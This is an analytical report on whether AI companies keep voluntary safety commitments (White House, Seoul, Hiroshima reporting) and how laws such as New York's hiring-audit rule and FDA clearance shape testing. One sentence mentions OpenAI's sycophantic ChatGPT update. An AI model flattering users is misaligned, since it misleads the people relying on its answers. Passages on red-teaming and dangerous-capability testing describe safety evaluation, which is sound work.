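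Anthropic published a study of red-teaming in August 2022, along with a dataset of almost 39,000 attacks on its models. Google reported tests for toxic language and bias when it introduced its PaLM 2 model in May 2023. That month, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyberattacks. Meta tested its first Llama model for toxicity, bias and false answers in February 2023, and described a much larger red-teaming effort for Llama 2 three days before the White House announcement.

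There is less of a record for the other three companies. Microsoft had published an internal standard that required teams to assess the impact of their AI systems. Amazon had published short guides to the uses and limits of some AI services, but none for large language models. Inflection had launched its first chatbot only in May 2023.

The commitments probably had little effect on whether OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models, but they may have affected which risks the companies covered or how much they disclosed. In 2024, both companies signed agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. This was new, but the institute was created after the companies made their promises, and its creation may have mattered more than the promises did.

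The commitments could have made more difference at companies with less of a testing record. But six of the 16 companies, including IBM and Apple, had published nothing by the end of 2024 that earned a point for red-teaming, so their publications do not show whether the commitments led them to start testing.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These were more specific than the promises to the White House. Each company would publish a safety framework setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to define the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that threshold, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies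 were to set their thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, as reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

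Three of the 12 frameworks can't be a result of signing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released theirs before the Seoul summit, though Google DeepMind did so only days earlier and may have had the summit in mind. Of the other 17 signatories, nine later published a framework.

The timing suggests that the commitment influenced some of those nine. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks within about a week of the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. If they had planned to publish anyway, they would have been unlikely to choose the same week. This is some of the clearest evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what AI developers did, though the change was in their written policies. The pattern of publication also fits the prediction that promises by a few large developers are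 more likely to be kept, since all the big American signatories that build frontier models published a framework and most of the signatories that did not were smaller.

### How a framework is supposed to stop a release

Most frameworks start with the ways a model could cause severe harm. The most common are helping someone make biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI progress by automating AI research. The company sets a threshold for each one. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat.

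The company then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. It might compare the model's answers to biology questions with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Testers need to bring out everything the model can do, so they may use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases it.

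Not every framework contains all these steps:

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Steps to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only seven of the 20 signatories (35%) have frameworks that address all four of these elements: thresholds, a testing schedule, steps to bring out the model's full abilities, and conditions for halting a release. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. This count is generous because METR recorded whether a framework addressed each element and did not grade how well the company carried it out.

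### What reviewers found in 2026

In the more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. For risk assessment, which includes testing before release, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. The other four companies failed that category.

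The overall grades partly reflect the institute's own views. For example, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The reviewers also relied mostly on public documents, and only five companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers' specific findings about testing are therefore more useful than the grades.

Reviewers found that the three leading companies documented their tests well and worked with outside testers. However, almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and some paid their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. None of the nine companies had run uplift trials on the models in the index.

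The link between a bad test result and a release decision was also weak. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, and xAI had no procedure for linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Companies rarely gave numerical thresholds, which makes it harder for outsiders to argue that a model has crossed one.

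Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not, about 16 months after the deadline. The two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had no frameworks either. Three of the five companies with frameworks already had them before Seoul, so the gap is weaker evidence that signing had an effect than it first appears. Among the other six companies, two of the four signatories published a framework and neither non-signatory did, but those numbers are too small to show much.

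### Test reports that came late or not at all

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later, and critics complained that the first version of the report contained little detail. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish more when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

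Google may well have done the tests on time. But people were already using the model while outsiders still could not judge the tests, which defeats part of the purpose of a public report. Calling the model "experimental" also makes little difference to the risk if anyone can use it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on testing that it usually publishes with a new model. The company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate system card. This defence is more reasonable than Google's if GPT-4.1 added no new dangers, but OpenAI made that judgement itself. The company later published some of the model's safety results on a web page.

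xAI was later still. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on its testing only in August. The company had also missed its own deadline in May for turning its draft safety framework into a final one.

In all three cases the company faced no penalty, and in two it relied on a label it had chosen. A promise to report on "significant" or "frontier" models leaves the company to decide which models those are. Competition probably contributed to the delays, since a company can gain customers by launching a few weeks sooner but gains little by publishing its test report on the same day. Because these cases are well-known failures, they do not show how often companies report on time. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the release and report dates of every major model.

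### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under the framework and said it would address that risk through its other policies.

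Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced such commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not promise to follow on its own. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

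That argument is plausible, but accepting it removes most of the original promise's value. A commitment to pause matters most when competitors carry on, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic presumably knew in 2023 that it would have competitors. Still, a company that openly drops a promise it no longer expects to keep is more honest than one that leaves it in place and ignores it.

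Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that companies began retreating before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

Some revisions added to the rules. Anthropic's framework now provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, Google DeepMind's covers manipulation, misaligned models and the risks of using a model inside the company, and Meta's describes threats in more detail. Overall, the companies tended to add tests and reports while weakening the promise to stop. We would expect this if they do most where outsiders can see it and least where it would delay a release. The additions may not be entirely voluntary, because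 several companies made them as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU.

### When companies held back

In some cases, a developer's safety concerns have affected a release. After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model in May 2025 with the stricter protections that its framework required, including filters to block dangerous answers. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the framework's security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against some kinds of insider, and the approaching release may have prompted that change.

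A stronger case came in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic kept it from general release and, in June, released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Withholding its best model from most customers was expensive, but Anthropic had good reasons to do it even if it had promised nothing, because a serious attack using Mythos could have ruined its reputation and led to lawsuits.

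In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

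Other developers had no obligation to wait, so the delay may do little to slow AI progress as a whole. It could still be valuable if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

The delay is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow down without a law, but it is much weaker evidence that voluntary commitments work. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own nine months earlier, and Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard. He had already called for slower AI development in a September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The decision may therefore reflect its leaders' views more than any promise to a government. Outsiders also can't confirm that training would otherwise have started in November.

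### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Unlike the commitments of 2023, the accord gives outsiders a formal role in checking the companies.

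The companies' pledge at first had no deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they agreed to a schedule when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. They face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

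None of the deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it was too early to say whether the companies had complied. It will be easy to check whether each company has named an auditor, but this will be stronger evidence of change at some companies than at others. Anthropic's framework already provided for third-party audits. Google DeepMind had no formal audit in June, and xAI's framework provided for none, so an auditor with real access to their models would be a clearer change.

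The order of the deadlines is a problem because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. An auditor could spend that month learning how the company works, or it could help write the standards it later applies. It also matters who pays the auditor, whether it can see unreleased models, and whether it can publish findings the company dislikes. The best evidence that the accord works would be a release that a company delayed or changed because of an audit.

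If the companies do comply, they may be trying to avoid stricter rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. If it abandons that idea, researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the companies keep their auditors.

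## Do voluntary reports show that firms monitor AI after release?

Voluntary reports show that some firms have procedures for monitoring AI after release, but rarely show what the monitoring found or whether the firm changed anything as a result. The main international collection of these reports comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme. Japan's guidelines recommend that developers of the most advanced systems follow the scheme's code of conduct.

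### How the Hiroshima reports work

The code of conduct lists 11 actions. The second is to find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after a system's release, and the fourth covers sharing information and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which organisations describe how they follow the code.

Developers, providers and users of advanced AI can take part if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. "Advanced" has a broad meaning here, and the first participants included a preparatory school in South Korea as well as OpenAI and Google.

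The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions. About eight touch on monitoring or incidents, including whether the organisation learns from incident reports, whether outsiders can report a problem to it, whether it documents its response, and whether it tells the public. Only one refers directly to what happens after deployment. The published reports print a shorter version of that question that leaves out the words about deployment, so some firms may have said little about monitoring because they didn't realise they were supposed to cover it.

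None of the 39 questions covers how many incidents a firm had, how quickly it noticed them, or whether it withdrew or altered a system. A firm could therefore answer them all fully and honestly without giving any evidence of consequence, the highest of the four levels.

Under the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, but officials don't check whether it is. They check only that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information, which stays private, and they can remove an organisation from the scheme's public list if its conduct doesn't match its report. But since officials don't look for mismatches, a journalist, customer or employee would probably have to find one first.

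This is weaker than the outside review of Keidanren's climate plan, and closer to the self-assessment of Responsible Care's early years.

### Who has reported

The OECD publishes every report on its website. It launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, which began a second round.

| Reports from | First round | Second round, to the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 25 | 35 |
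| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |

Japan started the Hiroshima process while it chaired the G7 in 2023, and it supplied more first-round reports than any other country. France held the chair in 2026, when the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, and the number of French organisations taking part rose from none to ten. A government's encouragement seems to affect who takes part. That is an effect of soft law, but it doesn't show that firms changed how they monitor their AI.

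Six of the nine Japanese participants in the first round reported again: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not by the end of November, although participants are expected to report every year.

When version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting framework came out, OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, and the Japanese communications ministry, 総務省, put the number at 57. Six months later, only about 20 of them had published a report. Amazon and Mistral had not, and Mistral had also failed to publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so these organisations may still publish one. More than a dozen reports came from organisations that were not on the list of pledges, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi.

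Filling in a questionnaire takes much less work than monitoring an AI system, so if only about a third of organisations do it within six months of promising to, a pledge to monitor deserves some scepticism. However, many of those that pledged were small companies, which may have found even a questionnaire burdensome.

### What the OECD found about monitoring

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025 and announced that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD, 2025). The reports show only that developers say they are taking such steps.

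OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists real-time monitoring among participants' widely used cybersecurity practices. It also mentions incident response plans and a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. The summary doesn't give the number of firms behind each finding.

Firms report real-time monitoring under cybersecurity, so a firm can truthfully report it even if nobody reads what its AI tells customers. Software that detects intruders would not flag a retailer's chatbot for promising refunds that the company does not offer.

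The communications ministry's guide for future participants, published in June 2026, gives examples closer to the second kind of monitoring. After release, a firm might collect feedback from users, review incident reports and run tools that detect unusual behaviour. In one example, a firm tracks fairness measures for different groups of people, then pauses the system and corrects it if the measures drift too far. The guide draws on the first-round reports but presents many of these examples as things a firm could write, so they are poor evidence of how common the practices are.

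In a more critical, independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined 24 first-round reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or piloting. Firms described their safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many of the questionnaire's questions ask whether an organisation does something without asking for details.

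The reports are also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. If one firm describes its general policy on incidents and another describes how it monitors one chatbot, readers can't tell which monitors its AI better.

### Working through NEC's report

NEC's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a useful example because NEC, a large Japanese technology company that sells mainly to other businesses, answered most of the questions in its own words. Its statements fall into three groups: intentions (what the firm plans or is considering), procedures (what it says it does as a rule), and evidence of use (a particular occasion, result or change).

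| What NEC reported | Type | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| It is considering working with outside parties on transparency about AI systems | Intention | Whether anything came of it |
| It monitors logs as part of maintenance and support, and acts according to the risk | Procedure | Which AI systems this covers, and what staff look for |
| It has written rules for escalating security incidents | Procedure | Whether a biased or false answer counts as an incident |
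| It explains problems to the customer concerned and makes improvements | Procedure | How often this has happened |
| It checks internet-facing servers for vulnerabilities four times a year | Procedure, with a frequency | What the checks found, and whether they cover the AI itself |
| It changed its policy on image generation because of the risk of copyright infringement | Evidence of use | What prompted the change, and whether any product changed |

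The log monitoring comes closest to post-deployment monitoring. If NEC sold the hiring tool from the earlier example, its staff might notice from the logs that the tool had started to reject more women. But the report gives no case in which NEC found a problem this way.

The best evidence that NEC uses monitoring is the change to the image-generation policy, because NEC names both the change and the reason. But the stated reason is that generating images carries a higher risk of infringement than generating text, which a lawyer could have identified before release without any monitoring.

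Some of NEC's wording also makes its practices unclear. NEC says that developers are "required/recommended" to run security tests, depending on the level of security needed, but readers can't tell whether tests were required or only recommended for a given product. Under the heading of independent external testing, NEC describes tests by security specialists from its own company or group who do not work on the project. Most people would not call these testers external, though NEC adds that outsiders assess the security of its generative AI.

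NEC says it shares information about incidents with the customers affected, not with the public. That is reasonable for a firm that sells to businesses, and the OECD found that such firms disclose information mainly through contracts. NEC's customers may therefore know a lot about its monitoring. The report is weak evidence that NEC monitors its AI well, but it shouldn't be taken as a sign of poor monitoring.

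### Anthropic's report and its accounts of misuse

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains even less about monitoring. Five of its answers link to the same section of the company's website, "Post-Deployment Monitoring". Anthropic can revise that section at any time, so later readers may not see what it said in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the reports relied heavily on links, and that larger firms relied on them more.

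Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes reports that Anthropic published in March and August 2025 about attempts to use its Claude models maliciously, including how the company detected the attempts and responded to them. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many appeals there have been, and how many reports of child sexual abuse material it has made.

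Anthropic's reports of real attempts to misuse Claude, and of the accounts it banned, are much better evidence of monitoring than a description of a procedure. To describe those attempts, Anthropic or someone who told it must have been watching, and the bans show that misuse had consequences. But there is no natural benchmark for the figures. If the number of bans doubles, Anthropic may have become better at catching misuse, or there may have been twice as much to catch.

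Misuse reports also cover only harm caused by users, so the company appears as the one that stopped it. A firm has more to lose by disclosing that its own model misbehaved or that its tests were inadequate. OpenAI made this kind of disclosure when it explained the sycophantic update to ChatGPT.

Reports under the Hiroshima framework are too infrequent to inform customers promptly about an episode like that. OpenAI's first report appeared on 15 April 2025, the same month as the update, and its second on 2 October 2026, almost 18 months later. Even if the second report described the failure, customers deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT needed to know much earlier.

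Developers also share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. This could make their monitoring more effective, because an attack on one company's model may work on another's. But outsiders can't tell how often the companies use the agreement, or whether a warning from one has ever led another to change its model.

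### Does writing a report change what a firm does?

Writing a voluntary report can lead a firm to monitor its AI more, even if the report is poor evidence of monitoring. To write it, someone has to ask each department what it does about incidents, and may discover that nobody is responsible for them.

There is some evidence that preparing a report changes how firms work internally. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 of the first 19 participants. Many of the companies said that coordinating departments, agreeing on terms and clarifying roles had been as valuable as the published report. They might not have made these changes without the framework. However, the changes concern how a firm is organised, and the article does not describe a company that began to monitor a system because one of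 the framework's questions had exposed a gap. Firms that found the exercise useless may also have been less willing to be interviewed.

According to the interviews, some companies wanted to show governments that they were ready for future regulation, and others wanted to reassure business customers. Both motives appeared in the older voluntary schemes.

When researchers at a meeting in Tokyo proposed scoring the reports, participants strongly objected, arguing that rankings would punish honesty and discourage firms from taking part. This concern is reasonable because a firm that admits to ten incidents may be monitoring more carefully than one that admits to none. But if nobody compares the reports, a firm that monitors its AI well gains little advantage over one that only writes a good report. Bogen and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that firms may resist comparison because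 it would expose their weaknesses.

Asking firms for facts that are hard to fake and not embarrassing in themselves could help avoid crude rankings. One such fact is the date of the last change a firm made because of monitoring. Bogen and colleagues recommend that firms state which practices are already in place, how these have changed over time, and which parts of their report an outsider has audited.

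Researchers can now compare the two reports from each firm that took part twice. If NEC's second report described a problem found in its logs, that would be better evidence of monitoring than anything in its first. But version 2.0 of the form replaced many of the open questions with ones that mix multiple-choice and written answers, and Japanese firms can now consult the ministry's guide to what a good answer contains. Fuller answers in the second round could come from the new form and the guide rather than a change in monitoring. A firm's account of a new procedure would be more convincing if it included the date the procedure started and something the firm had found by using it.

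### Smaller firms and firms that only use AI

The Hiroshima reports provide the least information about ordinary firms that use AI in their business. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues examined, 18 had at least 250 employees. Some of the smaller ones sold AI advice, so they had an obvious commercial reason to appear on an OECD website. Firms that deployed other companies' AI often did not know about the framework or did not think it was meant for them.

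Those firms may also find monitoring harder. A Canadian government toolkit for small and medium-sized firms that adopt AI identifies three of the code's 11 actions as especially difficult for them, including dealing with vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment. A small retailer can read its chatbot's transcripts, but it can't see whether the developer has changed the underlying model, and it may have no one who can tell whether a mistake is rare or the start of a pattern. Bogen and colleagues likewise found that small specialised providers often had little information about the systems they built on.

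This suggests that guidance alone will not get many small firms to monitor their AI, because lack of awareness is not the main obstacle. They need a supplier that tells them when the model changes and a cheap way to rerun the same test questions. Singapore's assurance pilot addressed part of the problem by finding each organisation a specialist tester, but it provides evidence mainly about testing, not about what those organisations were still doing a year later.

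Version 2.0 of the framework has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and the second round attracted a wider range of organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. Their reports should give a better picture of firms that mainly use AI, but will still cover only firms that chose to report. The surveys of Japanese firms found that even members of an AI governance group were behind on continuous monitoring, so firms that have never heard of the framework are unlikely to be doing better.

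## What do firms do when the law requires them to test an AI product?

Firms usually produce the evidence a law demands if they can't sell the product without it. They do so less reliably when they can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves much of that decision to employers, and both academics and state auditors have examined how employers responded.

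### The yearly bias audit in New York

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

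These duties fall on the employer, even if another company built the tool. Suppose the software firm from the earlier example sells its hiring tool to a bank in New York. The bank must arrange the audit, but the software firm holds the training data and knows how the model works. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission. Two auditors could therefore test the same tool and publish different results.

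The central calculation is simple. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then compares it with the group that does best, as AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the bank's tool has screened 600 applicants from two ethnic groups, A and B:

| Group | Applicants | Recommended for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
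|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group A | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women in group A | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Men in group B | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Women in group B | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and calls for a closer look. The ratio for women in group B is 0.72. If the auditor had compared only women with men, the ratio would have been 0.87, and comparing only group B with group A would have given 0.85. The law requires audits to cover combinations of sex and ethnicity, so the bank's audit would have to include the 0.72.

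But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the bank could publish a ratio of 0.72, keep using the tool and still comply. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other evidence.

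Two banks could buy the same hiring tool and have different duties. A bank that interviews everyone the tool scores above 70 needs an audit, but one that tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, with no more weight than a candidate's experience, does not. Nobody outside the second bank can see how much weight its recruiters give the score, and they may follow it almost every time.

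The city can fine employers between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer that expects a bad audit may prefer to risk the fine.

### A check of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what an ordinary job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked everything the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

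| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Most of the sample came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to shops or restaurants.

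The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Some employers were presumably in breach, either because they had never heard of the law or because they had an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

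The compliance rate can't be calculated from the study because it doesn't establish how many employers the law covers. If a fifth of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city used a covered tool, the 14 posted audits would mean that about 26% of them had complied. If half did, the rate would be about 10%.

The employers' replies suggest that the definition mattered a lot. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer that thought the law did apply to it said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. These employers responded to the law by dropping the tools instead of testing them. Whether that helped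 applicants depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer.

### Why almost every published audit looked good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. There is some evidence that employers withheld bad results, though the tools' results may have been that even. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8 and did not reply when the researchers asked about the removal. It may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the tool.

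If the audit firms are right, the law led to more testing than the 18 posted reports suggest, because some audits were done but never published. Those audits may also have led to changes, for example if an employer saw a ratio of 0.72 and asked its supplier to fix the model. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the duty to publish gave employers with bad results a reason to hide them.

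The published figures also have gaps. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on so few people is unreliable. Auditors left out a fifth of the ratios in the reports for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups that already face disadvantage.

Some of the testing would probably not have happened without the law. Within a month of the law taking effect, the researchers had found 14 audits from employers and five from software suppliers that the law didn't cover. The law also created a market for audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit firm, describe software they built to automate audits. But nobody measured how many employers were testing their tools privately before July 2023, so the size of the law's effect is unknown.

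### What the city's inspectors missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective". The review examined the city department that enforces the law and covered the law's first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025. Checks by officials could make the law work even if academics find compliance hard to check.

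The city department examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The potential violations could be spread across more than half of the companies or concentrated in a few poor audits.

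How the city chose the 32 companies is more worrying than the number. It took them from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of companies that had already published audits, so the review missed any employer that used a covered tool but published nothing.

Such an employer also had little to fear from complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Applicants would have struggled to complain in any case, since they rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score. The department received very few complaints, but that is almost no evidence of how many employers complied.

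The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it may look at some of them.

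It is unclear how far the city could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could do so but rarely did. Both may be partly right, because officials can read a company's website without any special power but may not be able to demand its internal records. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to expect stricter enforcement, but the city's refusal to look beyond complaints is a reason to doubt that prediction.

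### Medical devices need clearance before sale

A company in the US can't legally sell most AI software that diagnoses disease until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. A company with software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, for example, would most likely apply for clearance, which requires it to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. To do this, the company describes what the software is for, compares it with the older device, and submits test results.

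A legal requirement to test almost guarantees some testing before release, but not necessarily testing on patients. A company might run its stroke-detection software on a few hundred stored scans and compare the answers with those of radiologists. That would show whether the software can spot a stroke in those scans, but not whether doctors who use it treat patients sooner or whether it works as well with another hospital's scanner.

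*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical evidence for 226 of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, or about 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Some companies may have given the FDA evidence that they never published, so the share of devices without any clinical testing is probably lower than 43%. Even so, a hospital often can't read the evidence for a device before buying it.

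After release, device manufacturers must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Recalls are the most visible result. A recall may mean removing the device, but for software it often means a correction.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

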